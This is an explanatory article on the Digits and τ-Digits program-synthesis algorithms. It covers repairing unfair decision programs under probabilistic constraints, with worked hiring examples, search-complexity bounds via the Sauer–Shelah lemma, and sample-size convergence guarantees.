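# Digits: synthesizing programs that meet probabilistic constraints (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019)

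## The problem: changing a program so that a probability comes out right

Digits is an algorithm for program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from a description of what they should do. It starts with an existing program and looks for one that differs from it as little as possible while satisfying a condition on probabilities, such as "the program approves women at least 85% as often as men". The name is short for "distribution-guided inductive synthesis". Aws Albarghouthi, Loris D'Antoni and Samuel Drews, then all at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, introduced Digits in 2017 to repair unfair decision-making programs. In 2019 they published an analysis of it and a faster version, τ-Digits.

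### Why ordinary synthesis does not fit

Most work on synthesis deals with requirements that a program must meet on each input separately. For example, a sorting program is correct if, for every list, it returns that list in order. One badly sorted list proves the program wrong, and a popular family of synthesis methods depends on this. These methods guess a program and check it. If the check finds an input with a wrong output, the next program they guess must also give the right output for that input.

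This method has nothing to collect when a requirement is about probabilities, because no single input shows that the program violates it. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a program that accepts 40% of minority applicants and 70% of majority applicants. No individual rejected minority applicant shows that this program is unfair, since a fair program would also reject many people, and reversing one decision would leave both percentages where they were. The evidence is the whole pattern of decisions, possibly over infinitely many inputs. Also, nobody can say in advance which of the rejected applicants a repaired program should accept, because many different choices would bring the two percentages close enough together.

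Besides fairness, *Efficient Synthesis with Probabilistic Constraints* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) mentions controllers that must succeed with high probability and randomised algorithms that must protect privacy.

### A hiring program that fails the 80% rule

*Repairing Decision-Making Programs Under Uncertainty* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2017), which introduced Digits, starts with a deliberately tiny program. The program hires an applicant if the university they attended ranks between 1 and 10. It does not use the applicant's minority status.

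Whether this is fair depends on who applies. In the example, 10% of applicants belong to a minority. University ranks follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 10. The mean rank is 10 for the majority and 15 for the minority, so minority applicants tend to come from lower-ranked universities. The requirement is

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{minority}]}{\Pr[\text{hire} \mid \text{not minority}]} > 0.8$$

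In *Fairification*, a blog post about the paper, Albarghouthi traces this ratio to a rule of thumb in US employment guidance. He says he picked it for illustration and does not claim it is the best definition of fairness here.

The ratio is easy to work out by hand. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a Gaussian variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. Then:

- Majority applicants: Φ(0) − Φ(−0.9) = 0.500 − 0.184 = 0.316
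- Minority applicants: Φ(−0.5) − Φ(−1.4) = 0.309 − 0.081 = 0.228

The ratio is 0.228/0.316, or about 0.72. Albarghouthi and colleagues give it as about 0.6. The lower cut-off probably explains the difference. Under the bell curve, 18% of the majority and 8% of the minority have ranks below 1, where no university exists, and the program as written rejects them. Without the lower cut-off, they would be hired and the ratio would be 0.309/0.500, or 0.62. Both ratios are below 0.8, so the program fails either way.

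To repair the program, Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni keep its form and let the two limits vary. They show three programs that Digits could produce on the way to a good repair, with distances from the original of about 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2. The distance is the share of applicants who get a different decision. The table also gives the hiring ratios, calculated as above, and includes the program that hires everyone.

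| Ranks that the program accepts | Hiring ratio | Share of decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 (original) | 0.72 | 0 |
| 10 to 15 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 to 17 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 0 to 15 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| all | 1.00 | 0.69 |

The repair to ranks 10 to 15 treats the two groups identically, but it rejects graduates of the nine best universities and changes half of all decisions. The repair to ranks 0 to 15 is the best of the three even though it barely meets the 0.8 threshold, because exceeding the threshold by a wide margin doesn't make a program better.

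Hiring everyone also gives a perfect ratio, so it meets the fairness requirement. Fixing the form of the program does little to rule this out, since two limits set far enough apart let in practically everyone. The requirement that the new program stay close to the original does rule it out, because the original rejects 69% of applicants and hiring everyone would reverse all of those rejections.

None of the three repairs is the best possible. Accepting ranks 1 to 14 gives a ratio of 0.805 and changes only 15.5% of decisions. A much odder program, which accepts ranks 6 to 10, gives a ratio of 0.801 and also changes 15.5% of decisions. The first program raises the share of applicants who get a job from 31% to 46%, while the second cuts it to 15% by shutting out graduates of the top five universities. The distance measures how many decisions change, not in which direction, so it is the same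 for both programs. An employer who cares about the difference has to write it into the requirement, for instance as a minimum hiring rate.

### The terms and the formal task

The general problem has the same parts. The *input distribution* is the assumed probability distribution of the program's inputs, here the model of the applicants. The *postcondition* is the statement about probabilities that a correct program must satisfy. In the 2017 paper it is an inequality between a number and an arithmetic expression over probabilities, such as the hiring ratio; the 2019 paper also allows several such inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not". A *program sketch* is a program with holes in place of some of its constants, as in "hire if the rank lies between hole 1 and hole 2". Filling the holes in every possible way gives the set of programs to search.

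The *reference program* is the one that the result should stay close to. In a repair it is the original, faulty program; the 2019 paper uses the broader name "functional specification", since the same method can start from any description of ideal behaviour. The *error* of a program is the probability that it and the reference program give different outputs on a random input. This is the distance in the table, and the 2017 paper's term for it is "semantic distance". With 𝒫 for the programs in the sketch, D for the input distribution and P̂ for the reference program, the task is

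$$\text{minimise } \Pr_{x \sim D}[P(x) \neq \hat{P}(x)] \text{ over all } P \in \mathcal{P} \text{ that satisfy the postcondition.}$$

So the program must satisfy the postcondition, while its error only has to be as small as possible. However, a smallest error may not exist. If the hiring program keeps its lower limit at 1, an upper limit of about 13.8 makes the ratio exactly 0.8, which fails the requirement of *more than* 0.8, but every slightly higher limit passes. For this and other reasons, Digits guarantees a program near the best one, not the best one.

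The programs are written in a small language without loops. They can assign values to variables, branch with if-then-else and return a single true-or-false value. Arithmetic is linear, so a program can add variables and multiply them by constants, but it can't multiply two variables together. The language can still express some common classifiers. A decision tree is a nest of if-then-else tests, and a linear support vector machine compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. Programmers can also replace a loop that runs a fixed number of times by writing out each iteration.

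Even with these limits, the task is hard. Both papers compare it to E-MAJSAT, which Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk introduced in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*. The problem is to decide, for a logical formula whose true-or-false variables are split into two groups, whether some setting of the first group makes the formula true for a majority of the settings of the second. In program repair, the holes correspond to the first group and the program's random inputs to the second. Repair also involves real numbers and the goal of a small error, and Albarghouthi and colleagues state that it includes E-MAJSAT as a special case.

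Littman and colleagues proved that E-MAJSAT is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which means that it is one of the hardest problems in the class. In the more familiar class NP, finding an answer may take very long, but checking a proposed answer is quick, as with a sudoku. In NP^PP even the check is hard, because it means deciding whether more than half of an enormous number of cases are true. A repair method faces both difficulties, since there are too many ways to fill the holes to try them all, and judging a single candidate means computing a probability. Hardly anyone expects a method that is fast on every such problem, although nobody has proved that none exists. The result concerns the worst case, so some methods could still do well on the programs people actually write.

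Digits avoids part of this difficulty by giving the synthesis step a problem without probabilities. It draws sample inputs, prescribes an output for each, and looks for a program in the sketch that produces those outputs. This search can be done by a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or reports that there are none. Suppose the samples are applicants from universities ranked 12 and 17. If the program must hire both, the solver needs a lower limit of at most 12 and an upper limit of at least 17, and it might return 5 and 17. If the program must hire the first and reject the second, 0 and 15 will do. But if it must hire both and reject a third applicant from a university ranked 15, no pair of limits works, and the solver reports that there is no solution.

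Sampling also simplifies the arithmetic. A support vector machine with holes for its weights multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. Once a sample fixes the features, only the weights are unknown, so the constraint is linear.

### From checking fairness to repairing it

Digits grew out of FairSquare, a tool that could check programs but not change them, which Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues presented in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017). FairSquare takes a decision-making program, a model of the population and a fairness requirement, and tries to prove that the program meets or violates the requirement. It translates the program and the population model into a formula that describes a region of space containing all combinations of random values that lead to, say, a minority applicant getting the job. The probability of that event is the volume of the region, weighted by how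 likely each point is. Because the volume of an irregular region is hard to compute, FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find more and more non-overlapping boxes inside it, whose volumes are easy to compute. Their total weighted volume is a lower bound on the probability. Filling the outside of the region in the same way gives an upper bound, and the tool stops once the bounds are tight enough to show whether the program meets the requirement.

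This rigour takes time, and the bounds may close too slowly to settle anything. According to *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), which presents a later, statistical verifier called VeriFair, FairSquare "never responds incorrectly". In FairSquare's own tests, on small classifiers that predict income, it settled 32 of 39 problems within the time limits and found 21 fair and 11 unfair. Eleven of the fair verdicts come from a population model in which all features are independent, which makes every program fair by construction. Under the two more realistic models, 11 of the 21 settled cases were unfair. None of the decision trees read the applicant's sex, but several were still unfair because other features carried the same information.

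Albarghouthi and colleagues also repaired two of the classifiers by hand. They gave one decision tree a 15% chance of reversing a low-salary decision for women, and they shifted the threshold of one support vector machine. Both programs then passed under all three population models and lost one to three percentage points of accuracy. But repairing a program by hand doesn't show whether a smaller change would have worked. The next problem, already named in the 2016 paper, was to find the "smallest tweak" that makes an unfair program fair. Digits followed in 2017, with FairSquare as the final check on its output. *Fairness, Correctness, and Automation*, Drews's doctoral dissertation (2020), presents FairSquare before Digits and reports that Digits could repair programs that FairSquare had proved unfair.

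The 2017 paper could not explain why its search coped with dozens of samples, even though the number of ways to prescribe outputs doubles with every sample. The 2019 paper proves that the number of calls to the synthesizer, the component that fits a program to the samples, grows only polynomially with the number of samples. This does not contradict the hardness of the task, since each call and each check of a candidate can require a lot of computation. The paper also introduces τ-Digits, which skips calls that are unlikely to lead to a program close to the reference program. It compares τ-Digits with the original version on artificial problems and the 2017 repair problems, then tries τ-Digits on a thermostat controller.

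## How Digits searches, and why the search stays polynomial

The simplest version of Digits, which Drews and colleagues call "naive", has five steps:

1. Draw m sample inputs at random from the input distribution.
2. List every labelling of the samples, that is, every way to give each sample the output 0 or 1.
3. For each labelling, ask the synthesizer for a program from the sketch that produces it. For some labellings, no such program exists.
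4. Ask the verifier which of these programs satisfy the postcondition.
5. Return the one with the smallest error.

Nobody knows in advance which outputs are right, but a search through all labellings of the samples will reach the one that the best repair produces. The synthesizer may then return a different program with the same labelling, but with enough samples, two programs that agree on all of them are unlikely to differ on many other inputs.

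The drawback is the number of labellings: ten samples have 1,024 and 50 samples have about 10<sup>15</sup>.

### From a labelling to a formula

The synthesizer translates the sketch into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver. Albarghouthi and colleagues give three translation rules:

- An assignment v ← E becomes the equation v = E.
- Two statements in a row become two formulas joined by "and".
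- "If B then P₁ else P₂" becomes "B implies the formula for P₁, and not-B implies the formula for P₂".

The rules assume that the program assigns a value to each variable only once. Otherwise x ← x + 1 would turn into x = x + 1, which no number satisfies. Renaming variables removes the repeated assignments.

The synthesizer then makes one copy of the formula per sample, inserts the sample's input values and sets the output to the required label. Each copy has its own intermediate variables, but all copies share the holes, so a solution has to be a single program that fits every sample. In the earlier example, where the program must hire the applicant from the university ranked 12 and reject the one from the university ranked 17, the solver looks for limits h₁ and h₂ that satisfy

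$$(h_1 \le 12 \le h_2) \;\wedge\; \neg\,(h_1 \le 17 \le h_2)$$

If the solver finds that no values work, no program in the sketch produces this labelling. The search relies on this guarantee whenever it discards anything.

Often many programs fit, and the solver could return any of them. To get a program close to the original, the 2017 implementation has the solver roughly minimise the sum of |(hᵢ − cᵢ)/cᵢ|, where the hᵢ are the hole values and the cᵢ are the original constants. Small changes to the constants tend to change few decisions, but this isn't guaranteed.

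### Adding one sample at a time

Digits arranges the labellings in a binary tree, or trie. The root is the empty labelling and holds the reference program. A node at depth k is a labelling of the first k samples, and its two children extend that labelling with a 0 or a 1 for the next sample. Once Digits has processed all nodes at one depth, it draws another sample and starts on the next level. The user doesn't have to choose the number of samples in advance, and can stop the search at any time and keep the best correct program found so far.

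A full tree of depth m has 2<sup>m+1</sup> − 1 nodes, about twice as many as there are labellings of m samples. But Digits doesn't need to call the synthesizer for every node. The program at a node gives an output on the next sample, so it fits one of the two children. That child inherits the program, and only the other child needs a call. Albarghouthi and colleagues call this solution propagation. The verifier also doesn't have to check the inherited program again. By itself, solution propagation only reduces the number of synthesizer calls to 2<sup>m</sup> − 1, which is no real improvement on the naive version, although many of the calls now involve fewer samples.

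The larger saving comes from failed calls. If no program fits the labels of the first k samples, none will fit after more samples are added, because each sample adds a constraint. Digits therefore skips the whole branch below a failed node.

Conflict-driven pruning uses a failure on one branch to rule out others. When a formula has no solution, an SMT solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that already contradict each other. Suppose the samples in the hiring example are applicants from universities ranked 12, 3, 17 and 15, and Digits looks for a program that hires 12 and 17 but rejects 3 and 15. This fails because any limits that admit 12 and 17 also admit 15. The core consists of the constraints on those three applicants, since the contradiction doesn't depend on 3. Digits stores the core. If it later reaches the labelling that also hires 3, it can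 reject that labelling without calling the solver.

### A run with three calls

Drews and colleagues illustrate the search with programs that accept a number if it is in the interval [0, a], where a is the only hole. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In the reference program, a is 0.3. The postcondition requires a program to accept at least half of all inputs, so a must be at least 0.5. A program's error is the distance between its a and 0.3, so the smallest error a correct program can have is 0.2.

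Suppose the first sample is 0.4. The reference program, [0, 0.3], rejects it, so the "reject" child inherits that program. For the "accept" child, Digits calls the synthesizer, which might return [0, 1]. Digits then draws a second sample, 0.6. [0, 0.3] rejects it and [0, 1] accepts it, so each passes to one child, and Digits calls the synthesizer for the other two children. One needs a program that rejects 0.4 and accepts 0.6, which is impossible. The other needs a program that accepts 0.4 and rejects 0.6, and the synthesizer might return [0, 0.5].

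| Label of 0.4 | Label of 0.6 | Program | Origin | Inputs accepted | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reject | reject | [0, 0.3] | reference program | 30% | 0 |
| accept | accept | [0, 1] | first call | 100% | 0.7 |
| reject | accept | none | second call | – | – |
| accept | reject | [0, 0.5] | third call | 50% | 0.2 |

Two of the programs are correct, and Digits returns [0, 0.5] because its error is smaller.

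The result of this run depends partly on luck. On the third call, the synthesizer could also have returned [0, 0.45], which fits both samples but accepts too few inputs. Digits would then have been left with [0, 1] and an error of 0.7. With more samples, the result depends less on luck. If a third sample is added at 0.52, one of the calls requires a program that accepts 0.4 and 0.52 and rejects 0.6. Every such program is correct and has an error of at most 0.3.

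### Why most labellings are impossible

One of the four labellings in the example was not realizable, and the proportion of unrealizable labellings rises quickly with the number of samples. If m samples lie on a line, a program [0, a] accepts all samples up to a and rejects the rest. The labelling depends only on how many samples the program accepts, from 0 to m, so only m + 1 of the 2<sup>m</sup> labellings are realizable. With 20 samples, that is 21 out of about a million.

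The *growth function* of a sketch gives, for each m, the maximum number of realizable labellings over all sets of m inputs. The *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the largest m for which this number is 2<sup>m</sup>, meaning that programs in the sketch can produce every labelling of some set of m inputs.

The programs [0, a] have VC dimension 1. They can label any single positive input either way, but they can't reject the smaller of two inputs and accept the larger. The hiring sketch, which has two limits, has VC dimension 2 because it can't accept the outer two of three ranks and reject the middle one. Straight lines that divide a plane into an accepted and a rejected side have VC dimension 3. A line can separate the three corners of a triangle in every possible way, but no line can put two opposite corners of a square on one side and the remaining two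 on the other. Every sketch in the loop-free language of Digits has a finite VC dimension.

A finite VC dimension d limits the growth function for all larger m too. This is the Sauer–Shelah lemma, which Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published independently in 1972. In the exact form that appears in *VC-Dimension vs Degree* (2025), the number of realizable labellings of m inputs is at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d} \binom{m}{i} = 1 + m + \frac{m(m-1)}{2} + \dots + \binom{m}{d}$$

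Once m is at least d, this sum is at most (em/d)<sup>d</sup>, so for a fixed sketch it grows no faster than m<sup>d</sup>. A growth function either equals 2<sup>m</sup> for every m or is bounded by a polynomial. The interval programs reach the sum exactly, with 1 + m labellings, as does the hiring sketch, with 1 + m + m(m − 1)/2.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) proves the lemma by induction. B(m, d) is the largest possible number of labellings of m inputs when no d + 1 of the inputs receive every combination of labels. Each labelling gives a pattern of labels on the first m − 1 inputs. A pattern can occur with one label for the last input or with both, so the number of labellings is the number of patterns plus the number of patterns that occur with both.

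There are at most B(m − 1, d) patterns. The patterns that occur twice can't include every combination of labels for any d inputs, because adding the last input would then give every combination for d + 1. So there are at most B(m − 1, d − 1) of them, and

$$B(m, d) \le B(m-1, d) + B(m-1, d-1)$$

The sums of binomial coefficients above follow the same rule with an equals sign, as in Pascal's triangle, and the bound follows.

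### Counting the calls

Drews and colleagues link the lemma to Digits through an exact count. Write Π(x₁, …, x<sub>k</sub>) for the set of realizable labellings of the first k samples. Their Lemma 1 states that a search to depth m makes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{m} |\Pi(x_1, \dots, x_{\ell-1})|$$

calls to the synthesizer. The count leaves out conflict-driven pruning and assumes that the reference program belongs to the sketch, so that the root needs no call.

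The proof counts synthesizer calls level by level. When Digits has finished depth ℓ − 1, the nodes that hold a program are exactly the realizable labellings of the first ℓ − 1 samples, because the synthesizer finds a program whenever one exists. Each of these nodes has two children, one that inherits its program and one that requires a call. Depth ℓ therefore takes as many calls as there are realizable labellings of the first ℓ − 1 samples, and adding up the levels gives the sum. Adding a sample never lowers the number of realizable labellings, since every program gives the new sample some label. So none of the m terms is larger than the number for the full sample set, which is O(m<sup>d</sup>) by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and the total is O(m<sup>d+1</sup>).

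For the interval programs, the terms are 1, 2, …, m, which add up to m(m + 1)/2, or three calls for the two samples in the example. For the hiring sketch, the same method gives m + (m − 1)m(m + 1)/6 calls. With 50 samples, that is 20,875 calls, while the naive version would need 10<sup>15</sup>.

Abandoning failed branches is the most important saving here, because the search would be exponential again without it. If Digits didn't propagate solutions, it would make at most two calls per realizable labelling instead of one, and the bound would still be polynomial. Conflict-driven pruning plays no part in the proof. It removes only calls that would fail, and the number of successful calls is always one less than the number of realizable labellings of the full sample set. Even perfect pruning would leave those successful calls, and their number can be of order m<sup>d</sup>.

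The argument also applies to objects other than programs. *Tradeoffs between Mistakes and ERM Oracle Calls* (Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami, 2025) reaches the same bound for a machine learning problem in which a learner is given a list of inputs in advance and must predict their labels one by one. The learner can query only whether a labelling is realizable, and does not receive a function that produces it. It can still recover all realizable labellings of T inputs with O(T<sup>d+1</sup>) queries.

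### The theorem and the 2017 results

Albarghouthi and colleagues published detailed counts for their repair problems two years before the theorem. Neither paper compares these counts with the theorem, but doing so takes only a little arithmetic. The clearest test is a support vector machine with a single hole. Its weights are fixed and only its threshold can change, so the weighted sum turns each sample into a number on a line, as in the interval example. Lemma 1 therefore predicts m(m + 1)/2 calls before pruning.

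Within ten minutes, the searches for the three machines of this type reached 661, 628 and 598 samples. For these sample counts, the formula gives 218,791, 197,506 and 179,101 calls. The 2017 table lists the same numbers as counts of nodes that inherited a program. The two counts must be equal because each child that inherits a program has one sibling that needs a call. The numbers of realizable labellings are 662, 629 and 599, each one more than the number of samples.

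Pruning cut the number of solver calls much further. According to Drews, whose counts include one call for the root, the search with 661 samples sent 1,967 formulas to the solver, under 1% of the 218,791. That is about three per sample, one that succeeded and two that failed. So few can be enough because the samples lie on a line. If a new sample lies above an old one, every program that accepts just one of them accepts the same one. One such conflict with the nearest sample on each side rules out all the remaining impossible labellings. Digits still has to generate those labellings and compare them with the stored cores, but this takes much less computation than solving a formula.

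The decision tree dt16 has five holes and is further from the textbook case. Only 1,903 of the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> labellings of its 50 samples were realizable. By the count in Lemma 1, the trie needed 26,627 calls, and pruning reduced the number of formulas sent to the solver to 2,967, again including the root.

The polynomial bound is much less helpful for sketches with many holes, because its degree is the VC dimension plus one. Albarghouthi and colleagues' 2017 results for one support vector machine, svm5, show this effect as the number of constants left as holes rises from one to six. The sketch's VC dimension is at most the number of holes, which gives the limit in the fourth column.

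| Holes | Samples reached | Realizable labellings | Sauer–Shelah limit | Calls before pruning | Formulas sent to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 240 | 247 | 253 | 251 |
| 5 | 10 | 632 | 638 | 846 | 696 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,018 | 1,093 | 2,293 | 1,212 |
| 3 | 23 | 1,348 | 2,048 | 7,680 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 88 | 1,736 | 3,917 | 51,824 | 1,960 |
| 1 | 598 | 599 | 599 | 179,101 | 1,775 |

With six holes, 240 of the 256 labellings of eight samples were realizable, so Digits could abandon or prune very little and did nearly as much work as the naive version. The savings begin only when the number of samples is well above the VC dimension. With two or three holes, the real samples allowed far fewer labellings than the worst case, so the search can also take less work than the theorem's bound.

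The theorem limits the number of calls but not the time each one takes. A formula contains a copy of the program for every sample, and more holes give the solver more unknowns. On average, svm5 took 1.6 seconds per formula with six holes (410 seconds for 251 formulas) and about a third of a second with one hole (599 seconds for 1,775 formulas), even though most of the one-hole formulas contained many more samples. These times include checking the candidate programs, so the solver does not account for all of the difference. But when Drews and colleagues later tried increasingly long loops in a thermostat controller, they also found that harder formulas sharply reduced the number of samples the search could reach.

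## What the method guarantees, and how a threshold speeds it up

In the run with two samples, the quality of the result depended partly on luck. Albarghouthi and colleagues proved that with enough samples, Digits very probably finds a correct program, no matter which fitting programs the synthesizer returns. The sketch must contain a correct program for which all programs that behave almost the same are also correct.

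### Programs with room around them

A program's error is its distance from the reference program, and the distance between any two programs is defined the same way. A program is *α-robust* if every program in the sketch within distance α of it satisfies the postcondition.

In the interval example, [0, a] is correct if a is at least 0.5, and the distance between two programs is the difference between their values of a. The program [0, 0.6] is 0.1-robust because all programs from [0, 0.5] to [0, 0.7] are correct. The program [0, 0.5] is correct but not α-robust for any positive α, because every program with a smaller a, such as [0, 0.499], is incorrect.

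Drews and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, which covers only programs at a distance less than α. The convergence theorem needs "at most α", because Digits may find a program at a distance of exactly α. Drews returned to the 2017 definition in his dissertation.

### Why enough samples pin a program down

A set of samples is an *ε-net* for a program P if every program in the sketch that gives the same outputs as P on all the samples is at most ε away from P. For [0, 0.6] and ε = 0.05, the samples form an ε-net if at least one lies between 0.55 and 0.6 and at least one between 0.6 and 0.65. Any interval that accepts the lower sample and rejects the upper one must end between 0.55 and 0.65.

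*Bounding Sample Size with the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Shawe-Taylor, Anthony and Biggs, 1989) starts with an easy case, which here is a sketch containing only N programs. A program more than ε away from the target agrees with it on one random sample with probability below 1 − ε, and on all m samples with probability below (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. The samples fail to form an ε-net if any such program agrees with the target on all of them. The chance of this is below N(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, which shrinks exponentially as m grows.

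A sketch with real-valued holes contains infinitely many programs, so this bound is useless for it. The standard proof adds an imaginary second batch of m samples. Suppose a program more than ε away from the target agrees with it on the whole first batch. On the second batch, the program will probably disagree with the target on at least εm/2 samples, half the expected number. Both batches come from the same distribution, so every way of dividing the 2m samples into two halves is equally likely. The chance that all the disagreements land in the second half is at most 2<sup>−εm/2</sup>.

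Programs that label the 2m samples the same way count as one case here, and by the Sauer–Shelah lemma the number of labellings is at most a polynomial in m. The total chance of failure is therefore at most twice this polynomial times 2<sup>−εm/2</sup>, which goes to zero as m grows. This argument requires a finite VC dimension, which loop-free sketches always have. *Synthesizing Machine Learning Programs with PAC Guarantees via Statistical Sketching* (2021) notes this restriction in its comparison with Digits.

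### The convergence theorem

Suppose a sketch has VC dimension d and contains an α-robust program R. Choose an ε of at most α and an acceptable failure probability δ. If the number of samples is

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(4\log_2\frac{2}{\delta} + 8d\log_2\frac{13}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, Digits finds a correct program at a distance of at most ε from R. The proof has four steps:

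1. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the samples form an ε-net for R.
2. R produces some labelling of the samples. Digits reaches this labelling, because it discards only labellings that no program in the sketch produces.
3. The program P that Digits holds for this labelling may not be R, but it agrees with R on every sample. By the definition of an ε-net, it is at most ε away from R.
4. Since ε is at most α and R is α-robust, P is correct.

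If P and the reference program give different outputs on some input, R must differ from at least one of them on that input. The error of P is therefore at most the error of R plus ε. Digits returns the correct program with the smallest error, so its result is at least as good as P.

The proof does not depend on how the synthesizer chooses among fitting programs. Keeping the constants close to their original values may lead to good repairs sooner, but the guarantee holds without it. The proof assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes.

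### How many samples this takes

The papers on Digits don't work out any numbers from the formula. With ε = δ = 0.05, it gives about 1,710 samples for d = 1 and about 6,840 for d = 5. Increasing confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 530 samples, while increasing precision by halving ε to 0.025 more than doubles the number for d = 1, to about 3,740.

The 2017 searches stayed far below these numbers. The largest sample, 661, was for a support vector machine with one hole, so d = 1. With δ = 0.05, the formula then guarantees only an ε of about 0.115. Digits found a repair with an error of 0.06, which is already within 0.06 of the best because errors can't be negative. Two of the searches on support vector machines with five holes reached only 10 samples. For d = 5, the formula gives 170 samples even for ε = 1, which would guarantee nothing.

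However, the formula gives a larger sample size than necessary. It comes from *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989), where the bound requires only the larger of the two terms, not their sum. That reduces 1,710 samples to 1,284. Shawe-Taylor and colleagues improved the proof by making the imaginary second batch larger than the first. Their bound, which applies when d is greater than 1, gives about 1,330 samples for d = 5, a fifth of the number from the Digits formula.

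Simple sketches need even fewer samples. Blumer and colleagues prove this directly for rectangles, and a similar argument works for the intervals [0, a]. The samples form an ε-net if they hit a strip of probability ε on each side of the target's endpoint. All m samples miss a given strip with probability (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>, so they fail to form an ε-net with probability at most 2(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. For ε = δ = 0.05, 72 samples are enough.

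The same argument covers any program that compares a number with an adjustable threshold, including the support vector machine with one hole. Its 661 samples therefore guarantee an ε of about 0.006 instead of 0.115. At 95% confidence, this rules out any 0.006-robust program in that sketch with an error below about 0.054.

Better proofs can't entirely remove the need for more samples when the sketch is large. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that the number of random samples needed to learn under an arbitrary input distribution grows at least in proportion to d/ε.

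### When the best program is not robust

The theorem guarantees a program close to a robust one, but the task is to get close to the best correct one. Albarghouthi and colleagues point out that the best program usually isn't robust, because it lies on the edge of the set of correct programs. If it were surrounded by correct programs, one of them would normally be closer to the reference program. In the interval example, the best program is [0, 0.5], with an error of 0.2, but the α-robust programs only start at [0, 0.5 + α].

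Their answer is a weaker form of convergence. Let Δ be the distance from the best program to the nearest α-robust one. Then, with a probability of at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{error of the result} \le \text{error of the best program} + \Delta + \varepsilon$$

The proof adds the distances from the reference program to the best program, from the best program to the nearest robust program, and from that robust program to the one Digits finds. In the interval example, Δ equals α. If α = ε, the error of the program Digits finds is at most 0.2 + 2ε, which is 0.3 when ε = 0.05.

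If there are robust programs arbitrarily close to the best one, Δ goes to zero as α does, and the error approaches the optimum as the sample grows. (The 2017 paper has α going to infinity here, a slip that Drews corrected in his dissertation.)

Under some postconditions, programs can be only slightly robust, or not robust at all. If an interval program must accept between 50% and 52% of inputs, the most robust program is [0, 0.51], with α = 0.01, and the formula gives about 10,400 samples for ε = 0.01. If the program must accept exactly 50%, no program is robust, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

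Albarghouthi and colleagues expect few sketches to lack robust programs. They suggest testing a sketch by running Digits with the number of samples that the formula gives for a very small δ. If Digits finds no correct program, the sketch very probably contains no α-robust one, though it may still contain correct programs that are less robust.

There may also be no best program when an inequality is strict, as in the hiring example. Albarghouthi and colleagues then measure Δ from the limiting program. If an interval program had to accept *more than* half of all inputs, the limiting program would be [0, 0.5]. It doesn't matter that this program is incorrect, because the proof uses only its distance to a robust program.

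### Skipping labellings that are too far away

Larger samples give stronger guarantees, so Drews and colleagues looked for calls that the search could skip to reach larger samples sooner. For example, if the reference program rejects 50 samples, a program that accepts all 50 almost certainly has a very large error, so there is little point in looking for it.

τ-Digits therefore has a threshold τ between 0 and 1. When the search has drawn m samples, it blocks every labelling that disagrees with the reference program on more than τm of them. The limit depends on the total number of samples, even for labellings higher up in the trie that cover only the first few. A blocked labelling can therefore reopen later.

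In the interval example with τ = 0.3, the reference program rejects the first sample, 0.4, while the best program, [0, 0.5], accepts it. After one sample, the limit is 0.3 disagreements, so the search blocks the "accept" node. After four samples, the limit is 1.2, so the search returns to this node and explores the branch below it. If the limit depended on each labelling's own length instead of the number of samples drawn so far, one early disagreement would permanently exclude [0, 0.5].

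Once the search finishes depth m, it has covered all realizable labellings with at most τm disagreements. It still makes at most one call for each labelling it extends, so the polynomial bound holds for τ-Digits too. But Drews and colleagues leave open how many calls the threshold saves. The answer depends on how many realizable labellings lie close to a given one, a question on which they know of no earlier work.

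For the interval programs, the samples lie on a line, and each sample between a program's endpoint and the reference program's endpoint adds a disagreement. So at most 2τm + 1 labellings per level can stay within the limit. With 100 samples and τ = 0.2, the search makes at most 3,280 calls instead of 5,050. With τ = 0.05, it makes at most 1,045. The number of calls still grows with the square of m, so in this example the threshold reduces it by a constant factor.

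### The risk of blocking the right labelling

The threshold can also block the labelling of the program that the search should find. Let k be this program's error, the probability that it disagrees with the reference program on a random sample. The number of disagreements among m samples, X, then follows a binomial distribution with mean km. The search misses the program if X is greater than τm, so τ should be larger than k.

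The search can now fail in two ways: the samples may not form an ε-net, or they may contain too many disagreements. Adding the two probabilities gives a total failure probability of at most

$$\delta + \Pr[X > \tau m], \qquad \text{where} \quad \Pr[X > \tau m] \le e^{-2m(\tau-k)^2}$$

The added risk doesn't depend on the VC dimension, and it shrinks exponentially as the sample grows if the gap between τ and k is fixed.

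The exponential bound is convenient but loose. For m = 100, k = 0.1 and τ = 0.2, it limits the added failure probability to e<sup>−2</sup>, or 0.135. Drews and colleagues give the probability as less than 0.001, which is correct for the binomial distribution itself, and a more complicated bound in a footnote gives about 0.012. The threshold still has to be some distance above k, because with τ = 0.12 the search would block the right labelling about 20% of the time.

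### Lowering the threshold during the search

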